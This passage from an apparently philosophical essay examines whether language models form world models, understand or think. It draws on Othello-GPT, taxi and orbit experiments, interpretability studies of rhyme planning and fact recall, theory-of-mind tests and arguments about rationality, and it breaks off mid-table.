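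MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), a news article about the study, says that detours caused all the navigation models to fail. The paper's figures are more mixed. The model trained on random walks had an incoherent map, but it still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time when random detours replaced half its turns, and 74 per cent of the time when they replaced three quarters.

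The Othello networks showed the same contrast. Replacing 1 per cent of moves with other legal moves lowered the share of valid games from 100 per cent to about two thirds for the network trained on championship games, but hardly affected the one trained on random games. Vafa and colleagues conclude that models recover more structure from random sequences than from purposeful ones. Champions avoid bad moves and taxi drivers avoid roundabout routes, so their records omit many legal moves and routes. But there were only about 112,000 championship games, against 20 million random ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

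The taxi models do not clearly meet any of the three standards. All fall short of coherence, including the wandering model, which often failed to treat two routes to the same corner alike. Whether they meet the minimal standard is unknown, because the probes found information about location but the researchers did not alter it to see whether the directions changed. Finding a new shortest route does not establish simulation, because a model that tried out routes on an internal map should also have coped with a detour.

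### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained those paths with a law of gravitation that applied to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits also learns such a law. They trained it on 10 million sequences from simulated solar systems, each listing the positions of a sun and its planets at regular intervals. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

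The researchers reasoned that if a model has learned how a domain works, it should need only a little information to learn a new task in that domain. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The team trained the model further to predict this force, giving it the true value for 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

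They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly did learn the correct law.

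Part of this test was harder than it seems, because the force formula requires the planet's mass and a list of positions contains little information about it. A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, since a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but also takes more force to move. The comparison model received the mass directly. The difficulty of inferring mass does not explain the errors along a single orbit, where the masses stay the same and the force should fall with the square of the distance.

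The result is good evidence that the transformer lacks a coherent model of Newtonian mechanics. It is weaker evidence for P2, because Kepler's ellipses also capture real structure in the planets' motion without referring to force. The transformer could have learned something like them, and the experiment did not test for this inside the network. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that the reason for the failure remained unclear. The failure also does not show that networks can't find Newton's law of gravitation from orbits. Vafa and colleagues cite work by Lemos and colleagues, who recovered the law from orbital data using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

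Vafa and colleagues applied the same approach to Othello. They gave networks small sets of example boards with arbitrary labels of 0 or 1, then checked how the networks labelled other games. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for treating different boards differently. A transformer with no earlier Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves gave the first network no advantage on the new task.

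The networks tended to group together boards with the same legal moves, the only feature of a board that matters for predicting the next legal move. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the right legal moves. This result need not contradict the almost perfect probes of Othello-GPT, because the tests measure different things. The earlier experiments showed that the network uses its representation of the board to predict moves, but not that further training will make use of it for another purpose.

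### Choosing a rhyme in advance

There is no set of rules to check large language models against, so the evidence about them is more piecemeal. Vafa and colleagues' 2024 paper tested GPT-4 on a puzzle about seating three people, which is small enough to have such rules. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it judged further clues consistently only 21 per cent of the time. This shows that a language model can solve a puzzle without a coherent model of it, but GPT-4 is several generations old, so the figure doesn't measure how well current models do.

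Evidence on the other side comes from tracing how a model arrives at particular answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers built a more readable stand-in for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's own models, and used it to trace which internal features contributed to an answer. They then changed those features in the original model to test their explanation.

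In one experiment, Claude completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added features for "green" instead, it wrote a different line that led up to "green". The planned word therefore affected the words before it as well as the ending.

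Training by prediction favours models that work out likely line endings early. Poets usually have a rhyme in mind while they write the rest of a line, so the middle of the line contains hints of the ending, and a model that anticipates the ending can predict those middle words better. Although the model still picks one token at a time, an internal state steers the line towards a particular ending. This finding counts against Quattrociocchi and colleagues' picture of an answer as a random walk whose conclusion is only the point where it stops.

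Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on Claude because Anthropic does not publish its weights, but they can look for the same behaviour in other models. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning for rhymes in language models of various sizes, including Google's Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Its method is simpler than Anthropic's and changes a planned rhyme by adding an average difference in activations. This worked reliably in all the models when done at the last word of the first line, but it worked in only some of them when done at the line break, where Anthropic had found Claude's plan.

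The same paper finds that a planned answer is present at the end of a question, and that changing this plan changes the answer given. Even the smallest models showed signs of planning, though weaker ones, which agrees with concurrent work by Hanna and Ameisen. Planning a rhyme is thus not specific to one company's model or methods, though where the plan appears varies.

This falls short of a simulating world model. Claude had two candidate endings and wrote towards one of them, but the experiment does not show that it tried out a line for each and compared the results. The plan also concerned the text Claude was about to write rather than anything the text describes.

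### Recalling a fact in two steps

Another Anthropic experiment concerns facts about the world. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, Austin. It could also go directly from Dallas to Austin, because "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" often occur near one another. Anthropic found features for Texas active between the prompt and the answer. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, Claude completed the sentence with "Sacramento". They also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two-step one.

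The effect of the replacement is hard to explain as a habit of putting "Austin" after "Dallas", since the prompt still named Dallas and the answer changed to fit the new state. It is evidence that the model meets the minimal standard in a small area, because changing its record of one relation changed the answer to match the real relations. Merullo and colleagues' result on countries and capitals, which comes from outside Anthropic, supports something like the second step. Neither experiment includes a case like Canberra and Sydney, where the true pairing differs from the most common one.

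These examples were also selected because the method worked on them. Anthropic reported that it gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and the stand-in does not reproduce the original network exactly. Testing the explanations by changing features in the original model makes these examples much more convincing, but it cannot show how much of the model's behaviour works this way.

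Gurnee and colleagues make a much broader claim in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), which is that the representations a model can put into words form a shared store available to many separate processes. The idea of a global workspace comes from a theory of consciousness, but information sharing can be studied separately from consciousness. If a model has such a workspace, the same representation of Texas should affect its answers about the capital, the climate and the neighbouring states. A world model that runs simulations would need something similar, because simulating a change is useful only if the model also updates everything that depends on it.

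### How far P2 survives

P2 is a claim about every system trained only to predict, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. Othello-GPT is a strong counterexample. It was trained only to predict moves from earlier moves, yet it developed an internal model of the board and uses it to predict moves, even in positions that no game could reach. A sceptic can still say that this model is just an efficient summary of which moves occur together. That is the broad reading of P2, and on that reading P3 has to deny that the network represents the board, even though its predictions change correctly when researchers flip a disc in its internal model.

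The taxi and orbit experiments support a weaker claim in place of P2. Training a model to predict favors learning whatever structure improves its predictions, but does not directly favor learning other structure. Othello networks group boards with the same legal moves because the differences between those boards rarely matter for the next move. Training data made up of shortest routes contains no examples of what to do after a wrong turn. The weaker claim also explains why nobody has found signs of simulation in Othello-GPT. It was trained on random legal moves, and looking several moves ahead cannot help predict a random choice.

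The text used to train large language models only partly resembles the data in either kind of toy experiment. Like championship games and taxi trips, it is produced for a purpose, so it leaves out much that is true but not worth mentioning. But it is also far more varied than a list of taxi trips, and includes mistakes, corrections and arguments about what would have happened. Whether purpose or variety has the stronger influence may depend on the subject, and measuring this would require a test of coherence for subjects without a complete set of rules.

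Claude had also been through post-training, so its two-step recall is not strictly a counterexample to a premise about systems trained only to predict. A defender of P2 could attribute that ability to post-training, but would need evidence that the base model lacked it. The narrow reading of P2 therefore has little support as a general rule for large models, although it may still describe how they handle particular subjects. Existing experiments show that large models use internal structure in small areas, such as states and their capitals, but do not settle whether any of them has a coherent model of a whole subject that it can use to simulate what would happen.

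## Understanding, and what failures show about it

The taxi model trained on shortest routes often lost its way after a few forced detours. Many people would conclude that it never understood Manhattan's streets, and sceptics draw similar conclusions from language models' odd mistakes. Such failures could support the prediction argument's conclusion even without its premises, because they concern what trained models do rather than how developers trained them. How much they support it depends on what understanding is and on what else could have caused them.

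### What understanding consists in

Philosophers often begin with the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts are connected. Someone can know many separate facts about a subject without understanding it. A pupil may have memorised that a dropped stone falls 4.9 metres in one second and 19.6 metres in two, without knowing how distance depends on time. Understanding also comes in degrees, since a person can grasp more or fewer of the connections.

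This definition is a problem for the broad reading of P3. P3 denies understanding to any system that has learned only how elements go together, but learning how things go together is a large part of what philosophers mean by understanding. A defender can answer that understanding requires learning connections among things like stones, seconds and metres, while a language model learns connections among words. That answer works only if the model has learned nothing beyond the connections among words, and someone would have to examine the model to establish that.

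In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) recommend first settling which system a claim is about and what the system is supposed to understand. In "ChatGPT understands language", "ChatGPT" could mean the network alone or the network with a web browser, and "language" could mean grammar or the meanings of words. They then distinguish two main accounts of understanding: a model-based account, on which it consists in what a system has inside it, such as a world model, and an ability-based account, on which it consists in what the system can do.

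They illustrate the difference with two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measured distances and gets 83 per cent of the answers right on some test. EQUATION calculates the distance from

d = ½gt²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. It ignores air resistance, so it gets only 76 per cent right. Someone who thinks that test scores constitute understanding has to say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Someone who treats scores only as evidence of what is inside can prefer EQUATION, because it contains the relation between time and distance.

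An ability-based account can also favour EQUATION if the ability has to extend to new cases. For a fall of 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres, but LOOK-UP has no answer unless someone measured that exact time. The philosopher James Woodward ties understanding to answering questions about what would happen if things were different. On the moon, where g is about 1.6 instead of 9.8, a stone falls 3.2 metres in two seconds. EQUATION gives that answer once g is changed, but none of the entries in LOOK-UP's table apply there.

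The example of the one-line formula shows only that one system can be closer to understanding than another with a higher score. The formula does not understand gravity as a physicist does, and a physicist can also derive it from more basic principles. On a view that goes back to the philosopher Philip Kitcher, a model that includes Newton's laws of motion is deeper than one with only Kepler's laws, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. By that standard, the network that predicted orbits without a consistent law of force had a shallow understanding at best.

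Both accounts face difficulties. An internal model that has no effect on behaviour doesn't seem to be enough for understanding. If brain scans showed that a student's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but she kept misapplying it, most teachers would hesitate to say she understood it. An ability-based account has to specify how far an ability extends. EQUATION's success with falls in a vacuum might justify saying that it understands falling objects in general, or only objects that fall in a vacuum. The working definition in the first section combines the two accounts by defining understanding as grasping how the parts of a subject fit together well enough to deal with new cases.

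Some philosophers think understanding also requires the right history. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex, and that another patient, Alex B., whom it has never met, would have left it in exactly the same internal state. If the therapist understands Alex but not Alex B., the difference is entirely due to its history. This is Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment applied to people. History seems to explain whom the therapist's states are about better than it explains how well the therapist understands, since its advice would suit Alex B. just as well. Other philosophers require conscious experience, at least for understanding such things as grief or love, but that belongs to the separate question of consciousness.

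Chen and colleagues do not choose among these accounts. They point out that two scientists could agree about a system's scores and internal features and still disagree about whether it understands anxiety, because they mean different things by "understands". Disputes about failures often have the same source. On an ability-based account, a failure is itself a limit on what the system understands, but on a model-based account it is only evidence about the system's internal model.

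### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz develop a mostly model-based account with three levels, each building on the one before. A model has conceptual understanding of something if it has a single internal feature that connects the many ways that thing can appear, as Claude 3 Sonnet did for descriptions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects such features into facts, for example that the bridge is in San Francisco. It has principled understanding if it has found a rule that unifies many facts, so it no longer needs to store them one by one.

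Facts seem to depend mainly on a small network in the transformer that processes each token's vector separately after each attention step. It expands the vector into a longer one, filters out weak activations and compresses the result to the original length. In a simplified case, one unit in the longer vector stands for the Golden Gate Bridge, and a large weight connects it to a direction that stands for being in San Francisco. Whenever that unit is active, the network adds the location to the token's vector. In real models, features and facts are spread over many units. Othello-GPT goes beyond storing facts, because it computes a new board state for every list of moves.

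The clearest case of a network learning a principle comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues, who trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. This is addition on a clock with 113 hours, so 55 + 71 gives 13 (126 − 113). The network received sums and their answers but no explanation of addition. It soon got all the training sums right but most others wrong, like a pupil who had memorised part of a table. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent.

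The researchers found that the network had learned to add by rotation. It converts each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is the number of times the angles go round the circle as a runs from 0 to 113. It then combines the angles using the standard formulas from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the network scores each possible answer c with cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. It never has to subtract 113, because a full turn leads back to the starting point.

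One circle is not precise enough, since neighbouring answers have almost the same score. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles with different values of k. Two circles are enough to show why this helps. The values of k here are chosen for illustration, and the sum is 55 + 71:

| Possible answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 14 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
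| 14 | 0.998 | 0.712 | 1.710 |
| 21 | 0.903 | 0.998 | 1.901 |

The slow circle barely distinguishes 13 from 14, and the fast circle barely distinguishes 13 from 21. Together they put 13, the correct answer, clearly ahead of 14 and 21.

This is strong evidence that a network can work out the rule behind a list of examples. The network switched from a stored table to a compact rule only when training penalised large weights as well as wrong answers, which favoured the rule. But it did only one task. Unlike a pocket calculator, it found its own method, yet it could not use addition to work out how many chairs a room needs. "Principled understanding" is a fair name for the network's grasp of this one operation if the phrase doesn't imply a wider grasp of number.

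Researchers have also found simpler general procedures in language models. If a text mentions "Michael Jordan" and later repeats "Michael", a pair of attention heads can complete the name. One head marks "Jordan" as the token that came after "Michael". When "Michael" reappears, the other head attends to the token with that mark and raises the probability of "Jordan". The same pair can continue a repeated string of random tokens, so it does not depend on a stored association between the two names. Beckmann and Queloz do not count this as understanding a principle, because the procedure copies earlier tokens without explaining anything.

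They also argue that models' understanding is very unlike ours, because several mechanisms for the same task can work in parallel. For part of its training, the addition network had both a memorised table and a general rule. The researchers measured how well each did alone by switching off the components of the other. The network already had the rule while it was still getting many new sums wrong, and its accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent only as training removed the memorised answers.

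### The argument from brittleness

Sceptics infer a lack of understanding from mistakes by a line of argument that Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate with a student. She does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests, and he concludes that she has learned arithmetic. He then finds that she does no better than chance on tests by other teachers. Perhaps she cheated, or perhaps he reused questions and she memorised the answers. In general terms:

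(1) A system that has a capacity should succeed reliably at every task for which that capacity is enough.

(2) The system fails at some task of this kind.

(3) So we should be less confident that it has the capacity, because the capacity no longer best explains its successes.

A failure affects how confident we should be that a system has the capacity. As with a success, we multiply the odds by a ratio, here the probability of failing with the capacity divided by the probability of failing without it.

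Suppose a student who knows arithmetic would fail another teacher's test 2 per cent of the time, and one who had memorised answers would fail it 90 per cent of the time. If a student fails, the odds that she knows arithmetic rather than memorised the answers fall to about a forty-fifth of what they were. If the test was in a language she could barely read, both figures might be 90 per cent, and her failure would not change the odds.

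Most disputes about particular cases are about the word "enough" in step 1. Almost every task requires more than one capacity. A written arithmetic test also requires reading, attention and time, and a system that lacks one of these can fail even if its arithmetic is perfect. Someone who uses the argument therefore has to show that the system had everything else the task required.

In the early 1900s, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that answered sums by tapping a hoof. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). Hans failed when he could not see the questioner or when the questioner did not know the answer. These failures are hard to reconcile with the idea that Hans could do arithmetic, because a horse that could add would not need a questioner who knew the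 answer. The tests also showed that Hans had been reading people's faces, which changed without their knowledge when he reached the right number.

Mitchell gives a similar example from AI. A system did well on questions about diagrams in scientific papers, and it also answered them when researchers left the diagrams out. Something in the wording of the questions must have pointed to the answers. Although the system succeeded, this result undermines the claim that it understood the diagrams, as a failure would, because it did not need them.

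### Altered stories about false beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what others believe, want and know. Psychologists often test it in children with stories about false beliefs, as in the Sally-Anne test. Keller and Eisenmann review the results for language models. In 2024, Strachan and colleagues reported that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and did better than them on irony. But the tasks came from earlier publications, so they were probably in GPT-4's training text.

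Other researchers wrote new stories to avoid this problem. Michal Kosinski had an assistant who did not know his hypothesis write 40 false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. On another new collection of tests, GPT-4 did better than chance and smaller models, but scored about 10 percentage points below people on every task. These results count against the idea that the model simply recalled particular stories. It could still have learned the usual plot, in which the character who missed something is wrong about it.

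In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman kept the plots of standard false-belief stories but removed the false belief. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She cannot see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate. In Ullman's version the bag is transparent, so she can see the popcorn and the label should no longer mislead her. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, passed many of the original stories but still attributed the false belief in the altered ones.

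The alteration is well chosen because tracking beliefs and following the usual plot lead to opposite answers. The test with "my zebra by the yaks" works the same way, since only one of the two nouns could determine the verb's form. Ullman concluded that such models probably did not have theory of mind.

*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024), a reanalysis by Pi and colleagues, points to another cause. To get the story right, a reader must infer that the character can see the popcorn because the bag is transparent, and that she believes the bag contains popcorn because she can see it. Only the second inference clearly concerns her mind. Keller and Eisenmann report that many errors disappeared when Pi and colleagues spelled out what the physical details implied. The models had apparently failed to work out that someone looking at a transparent bag can see what is in it.

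If that is right, theory of mind was not enough for the task, and the failure is weaker evidence about theory of mind than Ullman supposed. His defenders reply that working out what another person can see is arguably part of theory of mind, so the added sentence may supply part of the inference that the test was meant to measure. They also note that the sentence makes the story less like the familiar one, so even a model that tracks no beliefs might stop repeating the usual answer. Adding an equally long sentence about something else would help to distinguish these explanations.

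Ullman's and Pi's results do not settle how well GPT-3.5 could represent beliefs. It might have passed the standard stories without being able to follow what a character believed whenever the facts changed, and it might have failed the altered ones despite having some representation of belief. Later models would need new tests. A test that works for four-year-olds may be a poor test of any model trained on thousands of descriptions of it.

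### When a failure has another cause

Linguists have long distinguished competence, a system's knowledge or ability, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. A fluent speaker who stumbles over a sentence when tired has not lost her grammar. Grzankowski and colleagues apply the distinction to a well-known failure of language models, miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". The model receives the word as tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as ten letters. The number that represents each token does not show its spelling, so the mistake is more like a failure of eyesight than of counting.

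Tokenization explains why a model doesn't see individual letters in its input, but it doesn't fully explain why the model miscounts them. GPT-4 could spell nearly all the test words in McCoy and colleagues' cipher experiments, so the letters were available to it from memory. A model that can spell "strawberry" and count to three has what it needs to count the r's. If it miscounts at first but answers correctly after writing the letters out one by one, it had failed to use the spelling it knew. If it still miscounts with the letters written out, the cause is something other than tokenization.

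Sometimes the fault lies in the training data or the test. Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry", and for decades critics of neural networks doubted that a network could recombine words in this systematic way. Researchers test this ability by training networks on artificial data sets that leave out certain combinations. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers did almost perfectly when a familiar word appeared in a new position but failed almost completely when the structure was new. For example, they failed when a phrase such as "on the table" was attached to the subject of a sentence if such phrases had followed only objects in training.

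Later researchers traced much of this failure to accidental features of the data, such as a correlation between a structure and its place in the sequence. When they rewrote the training examples to remove these features while preserving the examples' meaning, the same kind of network did significantly better. The original failure was real, but it did not show that transformers cannot recombine structures.

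The argument from brittleness still has force here. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small invented languages, each with its own rules, to teach it to work out a new language from a few examples. It matched people's accuracy on new instructions and made similar mistakes. Critics then found that it failed when an instruction called for more repetitions than any in its training. Misreading the input can't easily explain this failure. Someone who understands "do it three times" can usually manage "do it five times", so the critics had good reason to doubt that the network had learned a general rule for repetition.

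People fail in systematic ways too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two" and overlook that the story is about Noah. Early and small language models often made the same mistake. After studying a list such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", people often remember seeing "sleep", which was not on it. Grzankowski and colleagues see a parallel in some of the false but plausible statements that language models make. Psychologists conclude from these errors that people sometimes rely on association when a more careful process would give a better answer, not that people cannot check facts or remember words.

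Logical reasoning offers the closest comparison. Consider this argument:

All flowers need water.

Roses need water.

So roses are flowers.

The conclusion is true but does not follow, since the same reasoning would prove that cows are flowers. People accept such arguments more readily when the conclusion is believable. Psychologists call this influence of subject matter a content effect. It also appears when people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. They do badly when the rule concerns letters and numbers and much better when it concerns who is old enough to drink, although the logic is the same.

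Lampinen and colleagues (2024), whose results Millière and Buckner summarise, found content effects in language models on both kinds of task. The models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the valid one, and less confident on problems that took people longer. So anyone who concludes from these effects that models cannot reason would have to conclude the same about people.

But the similarity does not show that models reason. Beliefs about roses might mislead people, while a model might err because "roses are flowers" is a common string. McCoy and colleagues predicted that training on text would bias models towards likely answers, which would produce much the same pattern. The comparison with people removes one argument against understanding, but the case for understanding still needs other evidence.

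Looking inside the model can supply part of that case. Millière and Buckner describe how G. Kim and colleagues found that language models can form a general circuit for solving syllogisms, whatever their subject. Other parts of the model, which hold knowledge of the world, can override this circuit when the valid conclusion is false. The researchers found both the procedure and what interfered with it, so there is evidence for applying the distinction between competence and performance to these errors. The addition network went through a similar stage, when its memorised table still interfered with its general rule.

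### Right answers from invalid steps

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps often look like reasoning. Whether they are evidence of reasoning depends on how the model produces the answer. When a person does long multiplication on paper, each line is the input to the next, so an error in one line normally spoils the result. A correct answer can also follow from bad steps. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is right, but crossing out the threes in 13/39 gives 1/9 instead of 1/3.

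According to Millière and Buckner, experiments by Subbarao Kambhampati, Kaya Stechly and colleagues show that this gap can be large in language models. Whether the written steps were valid had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was correct. Models sometimes did better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps than after training on correct ones.

Nonsense could help because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. Some problems require a long series of steps, each depending on the one before, and a model cannot solve them in a single pass through its layers. Writing more tokens gives it more passes, and the useful computation might take place in the activations, regardless of what the words mean. This is one possible explanation, and it would not apply to every problem, since a model that needs a number from a much earlier step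 may rely on having written it down.

These findings weaken the argument, natural to inflationists, that a model which writes a sensible proof must have reasoned its way through it. They also weaken a sceptical argument, because if the written steps can be wrong while the answer is right, a foolish step does not show that the processing behind the answer was foolish. Researchers can test whether a particular step matters by changing it. If they replace a 7 with an 8 halfway through a calculation and the model's answer changes accordingly, the model was using that step, whereas an unchanged answer means it was not.

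### What a high score leaves open

As language models have improved, their failures have become a weaker basis for general claims about them. A recent model solved the unit distance problem, a long-standing question posed by Paul Erdős, by connecting two areas of mathematics in a way that people had hardly tried. Mitchell and the mathematician Steven Strogatz discussed this result, which is more striking than the Olympiad gold medals, in Quanta Magazine in July 2026. Nobody had solved the problem before, so the training text contained no answer for the model to retrieve.

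In about 2021, Mitchell described a program that mastered an Atari game but had to learn it again if someone moved the paddle by a few pixels. She said such machines could not apply their skill to anything else. When Strogatz later reminded her of this, she pointed out that the program was built for one game, whereas language models train on almost everything. The failure was evidence about the Atari program, but it does not describe language models.

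Millière and Buckner set out a more careful version of the sceptics' claim, that language models do well on tasks that resemble their training data and fail on others. Brittleness supports this view, because a small change of wording can make a familiar question unfamiliar. Millière and Buckner's example is the trick question of which is heavier, a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers. They write that models capable of advanced mathematics can still get variations on it wrong, though the study they cite is from 2023.

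The claim that models succeed only on material similar to their training data is hard to test, because nobody outside the companies knows what the largest models trained on, and almost any success can be called "similar to the training data". Mitchell says she no longer knows how to talk about transfer in mathematics, where nearly everything that people know may be in the training text. The claim predicts nothing if every success is explained as familiar and every failure as unfamiliar. To test it, researchers have to decide in advance what counts as unfamiliar, as they did when they withheld whole constructions from small models.

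High scores do not settle the matter in favour of understanding either. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam. Examiners use the exam because people who do well on it usually have other abilities that lawyers need but the exam does not measure directly. Chen and colleagues point out that this link may not hold for a machine, even though it is established for people. A person can hardly pass without being able to apply the law to unfamiliar cases, but a system that has read far more past questions might pass without that ability. Scores are also weaker evidence when developers train models to achieve them. Even the best models can become too closely fitted to a popular benchmark and do worse on slightly different questions.

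Mitchell calls success of this kind performance without competence, as when a student has memorised the solution to a textbook problem but cannot solve a variation of it. She also thinks the question of whether a model "really" understands is badly posed, because understanding has many dimensions. In work with her colleagues, for example, a chatbot writes a coherent short story but makes strange mistakes when asked about it, so it has one ability that usually comes with understanding a story and lacks another. On her view, deep understanding might simply be understanding along many of these dimensions.

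This fits the ability-based account better than a single pass mark does. It also makes the case against a model harder to overstate, because a model that fails to answer questions about a story may still understand grammar, rhyme, or the words in the story. To show that the model understands nothing, a sceptic would have to rule out each of these separately. An inflationist who cites one success has shown understanding of at most one thing.

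The Erdős result does not show whether the model understood the problem. Mitchell grants that bringing two unexpected things together is creative when it works. She compares it with EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's decades-old program, which combined mathematical ideas by the hundred. Most of its combinations were junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones. The recent model may also have tried many wrong paths, but if so, something in it had to recognise the right one. A model that could tell a promising idea from a useless one before completing the proof would have much of what mathematicians mean by understanding a problem, and far more of it than a model that generated possibilities until a check succeeded. The finished proof looks the same in both cases, so deciding between them would require a record of the failed attempts and of why the model abandoned each one.

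## Thought, belief and cognition of a system's own

A mathematician who drops one approach and tries another is thinking. According to P3, a language model could not be doing the same, however sensible its written steps look. Thought may include being reminded of something as well as drawing a conclusion. If a model's states lead to one another in these ways, that still leaves open whether any of them are beliefs, and whether the cognition is the model's own or only a useful way for people to describe the model.

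### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that thinkers are by nature rational and that ChatGPT, if it thought, would not be. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, set out the argument before replying to it:

(1) If language models think, they are rational.

(2) If language models think, they are not rational.

(3) So language models do not think.

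Both premises can be true if models don't think, because an assumption that leads to contradictory results must be false. A thinker is "rational", in the modest sense used here, if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or confirm its conclusion.

Premise 2 depends on what a model's evidence is about. According to Stoljar and Zhang, any beliefs the model started from would be about patterns of English tokens, not the world. If it concluded that Canberra is the capital of Australia because "Canberra" often follows "the capital of Australia is", it would be confusing a word with the thing it names, like someone who concludes that the city of Rome has four letters because the word "Rome" does.

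But what people write is evidence about the world. Most of us know that Canberra is the capital only because we read or heard it, and that inference is good as long as writers are usually right about capitals. Stoljar and Zhang could answer that a model would also need to believe that writers are usually right. They would still have to explain Claude's two-step recall of Austin, in which one step seems to go from a state to its capital. They allow that a model's conclusions might also be about tokens. Its inferences would then be correct, so premise 2 would be false and the model might be thinking, though only about tokens.

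They claim that premise 1 holds for the most part, which leaves room for the many biases that psychologists have found in people. Their reason is that if a supposed thinker never responded correctly to its evidence, it would be better to assume that it wasn't a thinker. This is plausible. Similarly, someone who pushes chess pieces around without ever making a legal move isn't playing chess at all.

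Gottlieb and colleagues answer with an argument of their own:

(1) A system that is being irrational is making incorrect inferences.

(2) A system that is making incorrect inferences is making inferences.

(3) A system that is making inferences is thinking.

(4) So a system that is being irrational is thinking.

An incorrect inference still seems to be an inference, unlike a counterfeit coin, which is not a coin. Three very different theories allow for incorrect inferences. Paul Boghossian holds that people who infer must take their premises to support their conclusion, and they can be wrong about that. For Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, an inference follows a formal rule built into the mind, and the rule may be a bad one. Cameron Buckner counts some judgments of similarity as inferences. He gives the example of lions that learned to attack giraffes stuck in a sandy riverbed, where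 the giraffes can't kick. A lioness who attacks when the sand is slightly too shallow gets hurt, but she has still made an inference.

The reply does less damage than it seems to, because Stoljar and Zhang can accept its conclusion. They can say that a model is no more irrational than a rock is, since it makes no inferences at all. To refute their first premise, someone has to describe a thinker whose inferences are mostly wrong. Gottlieb and colleagues give this as an example of a bad rule that a mind could contain:

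If it rained, the ground is wet.

The ground is wet.

So it rained.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, but the inference may still be correct by Stoljar and Zhang's standard, because the premises can confirm the conclusion. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days and the ground is wet on 40 per cent, including every rainy day. Seeing wet ground then raises the probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.75. A better counterexample would be a mind that concluded from "it rained" that the ground was dry. It would nearly always be wrong, but it would be thinking on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory. Nobody could tell from its behaviour that it was reasoning, though someone who examined its workings might find the rule it followed.

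### Thinking by association

Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that language models are neither rational nor irrational, which is also true of much human thought. Hearing "Paris", for example, may bring France to mind without any reasoning, because the two ideas are linked. Gottlieb and colleagues call a transition between mental states associative if one state activates the other through such a link, with no rule or other process in between. They claim that if language models have mental states about the world and think, the models probably think only by association.

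Their test for telling an association from an inference is how someone could change the transition. A person who ate lutefisk, a Norwegian fish dish, and was then sick will feel queasy at the smell of it. Learning that the real cause was poison on the fish doesn't help much. Extinction and counterconditioning do help. In extinction, the person smells the dish many times without being sick, until the link fades. In counterconditioning, the smell is paired with something pleasant. An inference, by contrast, can be changed by giving the person a reason. Someone who has concluded from wet ground that it rained will drop the conclusion on hearing that the sprinkler was on.

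They then go through the ways of changing what a language model does:

| Way of changing the model | Example | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More pre-training | A model that always continues "sleep" with "furiously" trains on Wikipedia and switches to "peacefully" | Extinction |
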